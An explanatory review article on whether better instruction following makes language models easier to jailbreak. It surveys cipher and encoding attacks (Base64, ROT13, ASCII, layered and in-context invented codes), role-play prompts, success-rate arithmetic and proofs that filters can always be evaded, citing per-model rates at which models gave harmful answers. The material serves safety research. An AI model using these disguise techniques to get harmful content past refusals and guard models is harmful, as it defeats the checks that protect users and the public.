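# Whether stronger instruction following makes language models easier to jailbreak

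## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. They power chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these assistants to do what users ask but to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is a reworded or disguised request that gets a model to do what it would refuse if asked plainly. Some jailbreaks put the request into a cipher, and others bury it inside a larger task or a long set of rules. These only work on a model that can handle the cipher, task or rules, so researchers disagree about whether better instruction following makes models easier to jailbreak. Some think every new skill provides another way around the refusals. Others think the skill that lets a model undo a disguise also lets it recognize the harmful request and refuse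 it.

### How developers make a chat model

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next word across a huge collection of websites, books and computer code. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, along with skills nobody set out to teach, such as reading common text encodings. Pretraining alone does not make a good assistant. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) explains that web text contains few examples of an instruction followed by a proper answer. A model fresh from pretraining also tends to repeat the bias and abuse in its sources.

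Instruction tuning addresses the shortage of examples. Developers train the model further on instructions paired with suitable outputs, and it can then follow instructions even for tasks not covered by the pairs. They usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback. People indicate which answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developers train the chat model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

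Safety training is the part of this process that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It uses much the same tools as the rest of the process and need not be a separate stage, so one round of training may reward a helpful answer to one prompt and a refusal of the next. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early analysis of why refusals fail, identifies three objectives behind a finished chat model: predicting text, following instructions and staying safe. The first two can favour answering a harmful prompt when the safety objective favours refusing it. Many companies also use a separate guard model to screen the chat model's inputs or outputs, so an attack on a deployed product may have to get past both models.

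### Refusals, jailbreaks and success rates

A refusal is a response that declines the task. To test whether an attack had bypassed refusal, Wei and colleagues submitted an altered version of a harmful prompt and sorted the responses by hand into refusals, on-topic answers to the original request, and unclear cases. The unclear cases matter for this subject because a model can fail to refuse without providing what was requested. It may not understand the altered prompt, or it may go off topic, for example by explaining how to make a bath bomb when the request was about a bomb.

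Older attacks on machine learning try to cause mistakes, such as altering a few pixels so that an image classifier takes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A jailbreak, as Shayegani and colleagues point out, tries to bring out unsafe output that the model can already produce. This is why a model's ability is relevant to the question.

The attack surface is the set of kinds of input through which a jailbreak could succeed. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack draws an answer judged harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a request commonly counts as a success if any one of several responses passes the judge. The rate therefore rises with the number of attempts, even when the attack is no better. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success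 in K attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^K, which is about 60% at 90 attempts. Two papers can report very different rates for equally good attacks because they allow different numbers of attempts, and their judges may also differ in what they accept as harmful.

### Instruction following, capability and size

Instruction following is how reliably a model does what a prompt asks, including any constraints the prompt sets on form and procedure. Capability is general ability as benchmarks measure it. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. All three tend to rise from one generation of models to the next, and studies often measure one and draw conclusions about another.

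The best-known test of instruction following is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a short program can check, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas or putting the whole output in a given data format. There are 25 kinds of instruction. In 2023 GPT-4 satisfied every instruction in about 77% of the prompts. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%, and concludes that most models had overfitted to the 25 kinds. On the paper's own benchmark, IFBench, which has 58 new constraints, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

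Several developers of leading models now report IFBench scores. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) objects that these developers use only the part of the benchmark that checks constraints, which a model can satisfy with a poor answer. None of IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction asks a model to decode a message or to carry out one task hidden inside another, and the argument about jailbreaks is mostly about those skills. A high score is evidence that a model follows small instructions about form, but not necessarily that it can follow a cipher well.

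MMLU-Pro, the usual proxy for capability, tests knowledge and reasoning with 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including mathematics, law and psychology (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024). Most questions have ten options. Instruction following affects the score only through answer format, because the scoring program picks an option at random if it cannot find an answer in the expected form.

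Training can improve one of these abilities without improving the other. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to satisfy constraints, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while its score on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, fell from 68.7 to 66.4. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that choosing training data more carefully improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but not on IFEval.

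A model's size is also an unreliable guide to how well it follows instructions. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 reasoning models on mathematics problems with added constraints. A 70-billion-parameter model met all the constraints on 41% of the problems and a 4-billion-parameter model on 44%, although the larger model solved slightly more of the same problems without the constraints. Fu, Gu and colleagues also found that training for reasoning often made a model worse at following instructions.

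A study showing that larger or higher-scoring models are harder to jailbreak does not show that better instruction following is the cause, or even that instruction following improved. Safety methods have also improved as models have grown larger and more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so it is difficult to tell which of the two a good safety score reflects.

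### The two predictions

Wei and colleagues made the pessimistic case in 2023. As models grow they acquire more skills, and each skill opens up a kind of input that safety training may not have covered, a failure they call mismatched generalization. Skills also combine, since a single request can be written in code, set inside a story and subject to odd formatting rules. They warn that scaling may therefore produce "a combinatorially growing attack surface" if safety lags behind capability. Their remedy is safety–capability parity, meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. *REFLECTOR* (2026), a paper on a defence against jailbreaks, explicitly links the worry to instruction following. It says that the ability to work out implicit goals and complete transformations in several steps also makes models more susceptible to hidden instructions.

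The optimists start from the same growth in ability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, argue that more capable models are also better at following safety guidelines and reasoning about a user's intent. They tested more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models and, from the results, forecast that any attacker of fixed ability, including human experts, will become less effective as targets improve. This prediction is also conditional, because attack success in their data depended on the ability gap between attacker and target. An attacker that improves as fast as the targets would keep its advantage.

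Both views appear in the survey by Shayegani and colleagues. GPT-4 resisted the jailbreak prompts then in circulation much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but Shayegani and colleagues thought it was probably more vulnerable to advanced attacks that target abilities the older model lacked. They also left open whether GPT-4 resisted the circulating prompts because it was a better model or because OpenAI had included those prompts in its safety training. The same doubt applies to any comparison that relies on well-known attacks.

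### Four meanings of "easier to jailbreak"

Some of the disagreement is about what "easier to jailbreak" means. It can mean that more kinds of attack can work on a model, so its attack surface is larger. It can mean that a fixed attack succeeds more often with the same prompts and number of attempts. It can mean that the best attack takes fewer attempts, less computing or less skill to find. It can also mean that a successful attack produces a more accurate and complete answer.

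Different measures of how easily a model can be jailbroken can rank the same models differently. In the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, one widely shared role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% against GPT-4, so GPT-4 was harder to jailbreak with that prompt. But several elaborate attacks that worked on GPT-4 failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because it could not follow them, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was harder to jailbreak with those. An attacker free to try all 28 attacks could get answers to all 32 requests from either model, so by that measure neither was safer.

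Yield needs separate treatment because a model can be very hard to jailbreak and still give an attacker nearly all of its capability once jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to Anthropic's models and measured how much their performance on science benchmarks fell. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of these models, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

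### Why success could rise and then fall

A simple piece of arithmetic shows how both camps could be right about different models. For a disguised request to succeed, the model has to understand it, then comply, then produce something useful. For a single attempt:

P(success) = P(understands) × P(complies, given that it understands) × P(answer is useful, given that it understands and complies)

*Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula for attacks that distort the images shown to a model. The formula is exact, and its factors need not be independent, because each is conditional on the ones before it. Its only assumption is that an answer cannot count as a success unless the model understood the request and did not refuse.

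Greater ability should raise the first factor, understanding. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B understood a large proportion of the disguised requests, while GPT-3.5 struggled. Excluding requests that the model had misunderstood made the measured attack success rates slightly higher. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that ability raises the last factor as well. The dispute is over the middle factor, compliance. Optimists expect it to fall as models get better at recognising harm, while pessimists expect it to stay high in cases that safety training has not covered.

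The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show what the formula allows.

| Model | Understands | Complies once it understands | Answer is useful | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Middling | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Strong | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.04 |

The weak model is safe from this attack because it can hardly read the request. The middling model reads the request most of the time and refuses only half of what it reads. The strong model reads nearly every request and refuses nearly all of them. The attack's success therefore rises and then falls across the three models, but the formula doesn't require the fall. If the strong model complied half the time, like the middling one, its success figure would be 0.44. To be safer than the middling model, it has to comply less than about 27% of the time, because its gains in understanding and usefulness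 would otherwise outweigh its extra refusals.

The probability that a model understands a given cipher cannot exceed 1, so better comprehension eventually stops adding risk for that cipher. It can add risk again with a harder cipher, which a model that handles the first one well may handle only moderately well. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a jailbreak. If each attempt has a 0.04 probability of success, at least one of 25 independent attempts would succeed about 64% of the time, though real attempts at the same request are seldom independent.

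Whether the product rises or falls is therefore an empirical question, and an attack success rate alone is a poor guide to the answer. The weak and strong models in the table have similarly low rates for opposite reasons. Making the weak model slightly better at reading ciphers would probably raise its rate, while the same improvement would barely change the strong model's.

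## Why safety training may lag behind ability

Pessimists and optimists disagree mainly about how often a model complies once it has understood a harmful request. Wei and colleagues gave two reasons why compliance may remain common as models improve. One is mismatched generalization, where safety training fails to carry over to some kinds of requests that the model can understand. The other is competing objectives, where training rewards the model for behavior that conflicts with refusing.

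### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, and the text is far more varied, so a model learns to handle many kinds of input that never appear in its safety training. The main example from Wei and colleagues is Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Pretraining probably includes enough Base64 for a large model to learn to follow instructions written in it, but safety training probably includes no harmful requests in that form. The model may therefore answer a harmful request in Base64 because it hasn't learned to refuse one.

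Like encoded input, an unusual output format or a long series of unrelated requests with a harmful one among them can take a model outside the cases its safety training covered.

A model is exposed to jailbreaks when it understands a kind of input but does not reliably refuse harmful requests in that form. When a model learns to understand a new kind of input, it is exposed there unless developers write safety examples for it or refusals spread to it without examples. Wei and colleagues argue that more data and larger models do not guarantee this spread. In 2023 GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, but they thought GPT-5 might. If it could, and its safety training did not extend to ROT13, it would have a weakness that GPT-4 lacked.

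Users can also combine a model's abilities. If a user can alter a request in ten ways and apply any selection of them, there are 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 options, even ignoring the order. An eleventh way raises the count to 2,047, and developers can't write examples for every option. The count overstates the problem because many combinations would confuse even a strong model, and a model that refuses under each alteration separately may also refuse when they are combined. Developers can't safely rely on those refusals, though, because *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together.

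Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published how they trained the models. Later researchers have seen the pattern it predicts. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), they have repeatedly documented that once a model can read a coded request, the attack succeeds unless safety training covers that form of input. The quality of the answers may also improve with the model's ability. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that attacks using ciphers and less common languages drew worse answers than the models' low refusal rates would suggest, and warned that these attacks may become more dangerous as models get better at the encodings.

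### Competing objectives

Competing objectives could make safety training fail even on inputs it covers. Developers reward a model for following harmless instructions, and a harmful prompt can include instructions that look harmless, such as style rules that an ordinary refusal would break. Pretraining also makes refusal less likely once the model has started to answer, because text that begins as an answer seldom turns into a refusal.

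Wei and colleagues trace this conflict to the objective that developers optimize in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, which with λ for the weight of the penalty is:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and r is a reward model's score for the answer. π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen earlier version of it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's. Developers penalize this drift because reward models' scores are sometimes wrong, and a model trained only to maximize the score may learn to exploit the errors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, found that penalty weights of 0 and 2 both gave poor results and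 that the best value was around 0.01 to 0.02.

In InstructGPT, the earlier version in this formula is a model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, as *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. The penalty therefore pulls towards a model that already follows instructions. Wei and colleagues described it, not quite accurately, as a penalty for drifting from the base model. InstructGPT's objective also has a separate term for predicting pretraining text well.

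If training found the exact optimum of the formula above, the penalty would have a simple effect:

odds of refusing after training = odds under π_ref × e^(reward advantage of refusing ÷ λ)

An exponent of 5, for example, multiplies the odds of refusal by about 148. If the earlier model was equally likely to refuse or comply with a prompt, the trained model refuses 99.3% of the time. But if someone rewords the prompt so that the earlier model is 1,000 times as likely to comply as to refuse, the trained model refuses only 13% of the time, even though the reward for refusing hasn't changed. The same trade-off applies to a larger model trained on the same objective, which is why Wei and colleagues think scale cannot remove it.

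But the penalty explains less than this example suggests. At InstructGPT's weight of 0.02, a one-point reward advantage gives an exponent of 50 and multiplies the odds by about 5 × 10^21, which hardly any rewording could overcome. Real training doesn't reach the optimum, and it applies the reward only to the prompts it samples. When a jailbreak succeeds despite such a light penalty, it is probably because training never rewarded refusals on prompts of that kind, or because the reward model scored the harmful answer higher. The first case is another example of mismatched generalization.

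Some developers have since dropped the penalty, at least when training models to reason. *DAPO* (2025) left it out because a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning training, lists several other projects that dropped the penalty and two that kept it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that the penalty still makes training more stable. Removing it would not end the conflict, because a reward for following instructions can still oppose refusal.

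The broader claim that the objective matters has better support. *Mission Impossible* (2024) changed the standard objective slightly, which made models safer on two collections of harmful requests without lowering their scores on a test of general quality. OpenAI has also changed what it rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained o3 to refuse, but trained GPT-5 Thinking with a method that judges the safety of the output. That should ease the conflict, since a safe partial answer can satisfy both aims. Wei and colleagues suggested going further by teaching human values from pretraining onwards.

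### What parity requires

Wei and colleagues say that safety mechanisms may need to be as sophisticated as the model, but they do not claim that this would be enough. This parity involves two different requirements.

Internal parity requires a model's own safety training to cover all its abilities, so that G includes everything in U. External parity requires an outside filter, such as a guard model, to be as capable as the model it screens. Wei and colleagues argue for external parity by noting that a filter unable to read Base64 cannot flag a harmful request or answer written in it.

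A filter can fail because it doesn't understand a request, but a model that gives a useful answer must have understood the request and still not refused it. A model with full internal parity would hardly need a filter. Using a second copy of the same model as the filter would achieve external parity, but the copy might share all of the original's blind spots.

External parity may also be more than a filter needs, because recognizing harm can be easier than producing the harmful answer. A filter can block whatever it cannot read, though this also blocks users with innocent reasons for writing in code. If the model replies to a coded request in plain language, a weaker filter may still catch the reply.

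### How small chances add up

Trying many different attacks raises the chance of a jailbreak, just as repeating one attack does. Suppose an attacker has 28 attacks, the number in the combined test by Wei and colleagues, and each fails 95% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^28, or about 0.76. If new abilities doubled the number of attacks to 56, that chance would rise to 0.94. Developers would have to halve each attack's success rate to about 2.5% to bring it back to 0.76, so a model could become safer against every known attack without becoming safer overall.

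The attacks are probably not independent, because many exploit the same weakness and some requests are easier to get answered than others. Suppose that only one request in ten is vulnerable, and that each attack works on half of the vulnerable ones. Each attack still succeeds on 5% of requests, but all 28 together can succeed on at most 10%. Without any assumption about how the attacks overlap, the combined success rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

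The data from Wei and colleagues allow a rough check of whether attacks succeed independently. Three attacks succeeded against GPT-4 on 93%, 86% and 86% of 317 requests. If they were independent, fewer than one request should have withstood all three, but about 13 did. For Claude v1.3, the same calculation roughly matches the observed number. These success rates are very high, though, and successes may overlap differently when they are rare.

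### Formal limits

Several researchers have tried to prove that some jailbreak must always exist. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved text generator and an ill-behaved one. The ill-behaved part starts with a small weight α. Each sentence of a prompt that is typical of ill-behaved text shifts the odds towards that part, by a factor of about e^β, where β measures how distinguishable the two parts are. They prove that a prompt of this many sentences can bring the model's behaviour within ε of the ill-behaved part's:

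(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Training that makes bad behaviour rarer lengthens the prompt needed to elicit it, but only logarithmically. For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30, which puts α between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. They estimated β at 5 to 20, so making α a million times smaller would add fewer than three sentences to the prompt. In their experiment with Llama 2 13B, about three sentences were enough to undo the model's trained behaviour.

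The theorem assumes that α is above zero and that the model's well-behaved and ill-behaved parts stay distinguishable however long the prompt becomes. Safety training could weaken the second assumption. If a model learns from many conversations in which a refusal follows a hostile message, hostile text becomes compatible with good behaviour and raises the odds of bad behaviour less. The experiments also had to use a separately fine-tuned model in place of the ill-behaved part, and they tested traits such as agreeableness, which are quite different from helping with a weapon.

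Capability does not appear in the formula. It could affect β if more capable models respond more sharply to context, but Wolf and colleagues did not show that. They did find that β was about five times larger in the safety-trained Llama than in the pretrained one. They conjecture that human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to bring out.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) explicitly assumes that a model can follow instructions, including instructions to apply any reversible code a user describes. It considers a censor that sees only the model's output and may not know a code that the user knows. A harmful text is still harmful in code if the reader can decode it. Any innocent-looking output could therefore be a harmful text in code, so a consistent censor must either allow everything or forbid everything.

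Better instruction following brings a model closer to meeting this assumption. Models in 2023 made too many errors to apply arbitrary codes, but Glukhov and colleagues expected tools that run computer code to solve this problem. In the proof, the mere possibility of a disguise is enough to defeat the censor, however unlikely the disguise is. A real censor can reasonably judge that a fluent soup recipe probably hides nothing. A censor that also sees the prompt may detect the instruction to encode, and the proof doesn't rule out the model itself refusing. Glukhov and colleagues add that a user can get around even a perfect check of each answer by splitting a harmful task into innocent parts, if the user knows how to put the parts together.

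They also use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, show that if a model can produce any finite text, an error-free filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which texts break the rules. A filter that is itself a language model faces the same limit, however capable it is. But Amer and colleagues stress that the proof sets no minimum on the average error rate. A filter could make infinitely many mistakes across all possible texts but almost none in ordinary use, and an error-free filter can exist if the length of outputs is limited.

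*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest formal counterpart to external parity. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. In the standard puzzle, the solver computes r^(2^t) modulo n by t successive squarings, while the maker uses the prime factors of n as a shortcut. The paper proves that a harmful request locked in such a puzzle can hide inside a prompt that looks harmless to any filter running much faster than the model, because only the model has time to solve the puzzle. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe and that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide among.

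The theorem proves that some model exists for which every faster filter fails. The model in the proof checks its prompts for hidden puzzles and carries out what it finds, behaviour that the 2025 paper itself calls contrived. The later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), replies that an outside body without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model, so one exception is enough. This is a fair point about regulators, but it has less force for a developer who knows how its own model behaves. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), goes further than the theorem, although the article also describes a much simpler cipher attack that got past filters on real products.

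Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources devoted to safety must match or exceed those devoted to capability. Their theorem about prompts supports only the narrower claim that a filter needs computing time comparable to the model's. Their theorem about outputs shows that even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail, because the harm may be apparent only to someone who can examine the answer for even longer. The 2025 paper also points out that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need aligning.

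Other impossibility results use different mathematics. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers defences that rewrite prompts but leave safe ones unchanged. If small changes to a prompt cause only small changes in its rewritten form, some borderline prompt must pass through unchanged, and under further conditions some prompts remain unsafe after rewriting. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any finite set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* notes that the proof does not show attackers how to find that prompt. A jailbreak that takes years to find is much less dangerous than one that takes an afternoon, and these existence proofs do not establish how long the search would take.

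### Whether safety can generalize with ability

The case for a growing gap assumes that refusals spread less far than abilities do, which may be false. If refusals depend on meaning, the model should refuse a harmful request in every form it can read. G would then grow along with U, and developers would not need safety examples for each new code. Wei and colleagues deny only that scale guarantees this, so one can accept their point and still expect it in practice. The theorems about filters do not rule it out either, because they concern filters outside the model.

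Whether safety training lags behind ability depends heavily on what triggers a refusal. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) presents evidence that models learn refusal as a special case, only weakly connected to a prompt's meaning beyond a coarse signal of harm. Training a model on a fixed refusal resembled training it to produce an unrelated fixed sentence. This only partly weakens the optimists' case, because a model can give the same stock reply every time and still have a sound basis for when to give it. A coarse signal of harm would be enough if disguised requests also triggered it.

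Training methods can also widen coverage. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) compared small guard models and found that one trained to reason before judging generalized better across languages than one trained without reasoning. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tested ways of teaching a model to treat a prompt the same with or without a jailbreak around it. The methods reduced jailbreaks at every model size tested, and the most effective one gave Gemini 2.5 Flash strong protection. Improvement at every size is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the same safety training generalizes further in a more capable model, as the optimists' argument requires.

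Safety training can also fail to extend to new situations, or even make models less safe in them. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training a model to refuse some kinds of unfinished harmful text made it more vulnerable to most of the other kinds. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that frontier models' refusals in text do not always carry over when the same models control a robot. The study used one wording per task and few trials, so its exact rates are uncertain. But these models are far more capable than any that Wei and colleagues tested, so the remaining gap suggests that ability alone does not make refusals generalize.

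## Experiments with coded and nested requests

If safety training lags behind ability, a model should become vulnerable to a coded request once it learns to read the code. Wei and colleagues tested this in 2023 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They tried 30 methods, including sending each request unchanged, on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful answer under five of the methods.

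| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Another role-play prompt | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Limits on writing style | 69% | 22% | 25% |
| Base64 request and answer | 3% | 34% | 38% |

Given harmful requests in Base64, GPT-4 gave 11 harmful answers and 21 refusals, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one harmful answer, two refusals and 29 unclear replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed on a harmless request in Base64, so it evidently couldn't read the encoding. About a third of each model's clear replies were harmful, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's three clear replies are far too few to show how willing it was to comply. Still, the counts are consistent with GPT-4 having learned to read Base64 without becoming more likely to refuse what it read.

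GPT-4 was much more vulnerable to jailbreaks when both the request and the answer were in Base64 than when only one was. Encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time, and encoding only the answer succeeded 6% of the time. Wei and colleagues infer that a model's refusals depend partly on what it has already written. If so, answering in plain English gives the model another chance to detect the harm.

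The simpler attacks showed the opposite pattern, and Claude v1.3 gave no harmful answers to either role-play prompt in the table. Anthropic had probably trained it against harmful role-play, since it refused even a harmless request in that form. That training evidently did not carry over to Base64. Like the two GPT models, Claude v1.3 answered every request when an attacker could choose among the methods. The set of attacks that worked had therefore changed as well as grown. GPT-4 was vulnerable to Base64, unlike GPT-3.5 Turbo, while role-play had become less effective.

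### The ROT13 forecast

Later results support the forecast that newer models would learn to follow ROT13. In the 2023 tests, 20 of GPT-4's 32 replies to ROT13 requests were unclear, seven were refusals and five were harmful. Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, found that GPT-4o, a predecessor of GPT-5, could decode 98% of harmful requests in ROT13. It gave harmful answers to 24% of them, but to none of the same requests in plain English.

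Harmful answers rose less than the improvement in decoding might suggest, from 16% of requests with GPT-4 to 24% with GPT-4o. Even that rise is uncertain, because the two studies used different requests and judges. Five of GPT-4's 12 clear replies (42%) were harmful, compared with roughly a quarter of the requests that GPT-4o could decode. GPT-4o therefore seems to have refused a larger share of the requests it understood, though 12 replies are too few for a firm comparison.

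*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, published in 2026, reports that none of the open models tested could decode ROT13. Two of them, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, could read Base64, and about a fifth of their replies to harmful Base64 requests scored above the paper's threshold for harmfulness.

### Conversations in cipher

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, held whole conversations in cipher. Their method, CipherChat, explains a cipher to the model and shows it a few exchanges before sending the harmful request. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in English and Chinese on 11 categories of unsafe request. In English written as ASCII codes, which use a number for each character, an average of 23.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies and 72.1% of GPT-4's were unsafe. Unlike GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 could also converse in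 Morse code and in the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4's better understanding and following of instructions. Their figures for requests about crime suggest that better understanding explains it. Human reviewers checked whether replies were natural and relevant, so a refusal could also pass. In ASCII, 48% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies and all of GPT-4's passed, while 37.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies and 68.3% of GPT-4's were unsafe. Dividing the unsafe rate by the pass rate gives an unsafe share among valid replies of about 78% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68% for GPT-4. These estimates are rough because the reviewers checked only 50 replies per cipher, but they give no sign that GPT-4 was more likely to reply unsafely once it understood a request.

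Other results in the paper show that a model can understand a cipher without giving unsafe replies. Claude 2 gave valid replies in ASCII 96% of the time, and none of its replies were unsafe. On the crime requests in Chinese encoded as Unicode, GPT-4 gave valid replies more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo but unsafe ones less often (10.7% against 26.6%). When Yuan and colleagues averaged over all 11 categories, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies more often, as it usually did.

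The examples in the prompt also had a large effect. CipherChat's sample exchanges included harmful answers, so they demonstrated bad behaviour as well as the cipher. When Yuan and colleagues used harmless examples instead, GPT-4's unsafe replies fell from 68.3% to 2.0% in ASCII and from 73.4% to 25.6% in the Caesar cipher, but only from 55.3% to 39.7% in Morse code. In a further test, the prompt mentioned a secret code, but the examples, request and answer were all in ordinary language. GPT-4 still gave unsafe replies to 70.9% of the English requests. Much of CipherChat's success therefore came from the framing and the harmful examples, which work without any decoding.

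### Measuring decoding separately

Handa and colleagues measured how often each model decoded a request and how often it gave a harmful answer. They used 50 harmful requests and added a sentence to each that nudged the model towards answering. In the table, the first figure is the share of requests the model decoded and the second is the share that drew a harmful answer.

| Form of request | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
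|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | – / 0% | – / 8% | – / 48% | – / 66% |
| Base64 | 100% / 10% | 86% / 46% | 78% / 44% | 0% / 16% |
| ROT13 | 98% / 24% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 28% | 0% / 6% |
| Swapped words, with a key | 98% / 40% | 92% / 66% | 82% / 54% | 90% / 88% |
| Two layered ciphers | 92% / 78% | 2% / 24% | 8% / 46% | 0% / 46% |

GPT-4o fits the pessimists' argument best, because its greater skill made it more vulnerable to layered ciphers. It hardly ever answered these requests when they were written in plain English, but it answered 40% of them when the prompt included a key for swapping the words. When Handa and colleagues added a second cipher on top, the rate rose to 78%. The second cipher made the attack less effective on the other three models, which could seldom decode both.

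The Llama results are harder to interpret because both models already answered about half or more of the plain requests, which leaves an attacker little need for a cipher. Swapping words raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers modestly, from 66% to 88%, and every other cipher in the table lowered it.

Decoding is also an imperfect measure of what a model understood. When the letters of each word were reversed, Gemini 1.5 Flash fully decoded only 8% of requests but gave harmful answers to 66%. Handa and colleagues found that models could infer a request's meaning from fragments. Their automated judge may also have counted some harmful text that did not answer the request.

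More capable models were sometimes harder to jailbreak. Handa and colleagues found that when two models decoded a cipher about equally well, the larger one tended to be safer. GPT-4o also refused most Base64 requests even though it could read all of them. The researchers think developers had added common encodings to safety training, which would explain why Base64 attacks succeeded less often than in the 2023 studies while less familiar ciphers still worked.

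### Codes taught in the conversation

Developers can collect safety examples for well-known ciphers, but not for every code a user might invent. Invented codes posed little threat in 2023, when Yuan and colleagues found that the models they tested could not use random substitutions for letters and Chinese characters, even after more than ten examples.

By 2024 the leading models could learn a new code from examples within a conversation. Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, taught models randomly generated codes this way and then sent harmful requests in them. A bijection here is a code in which each letter has its own replacement, so anyone with the key can reverse it. Because the codes are random, an attacker who fails with one can try another. The researchers could also make the codes easier or harder, for example by changing how many letters they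 replaced.

For most models, success rose and then fell as the codes became harder. A very easy code leaves most letters unchanged, so the model refuses the request as it would in English. With a very hard code, the model can't keep track of the replacements, and its replies become incoherent or unhelpful. Success peaks in between, where the model understands the request well enough to answer but refuses less often. In the formula for a single attempt, a harder code lowers the chance that the model understands the request but raises the chance that it complies with a request it understands.

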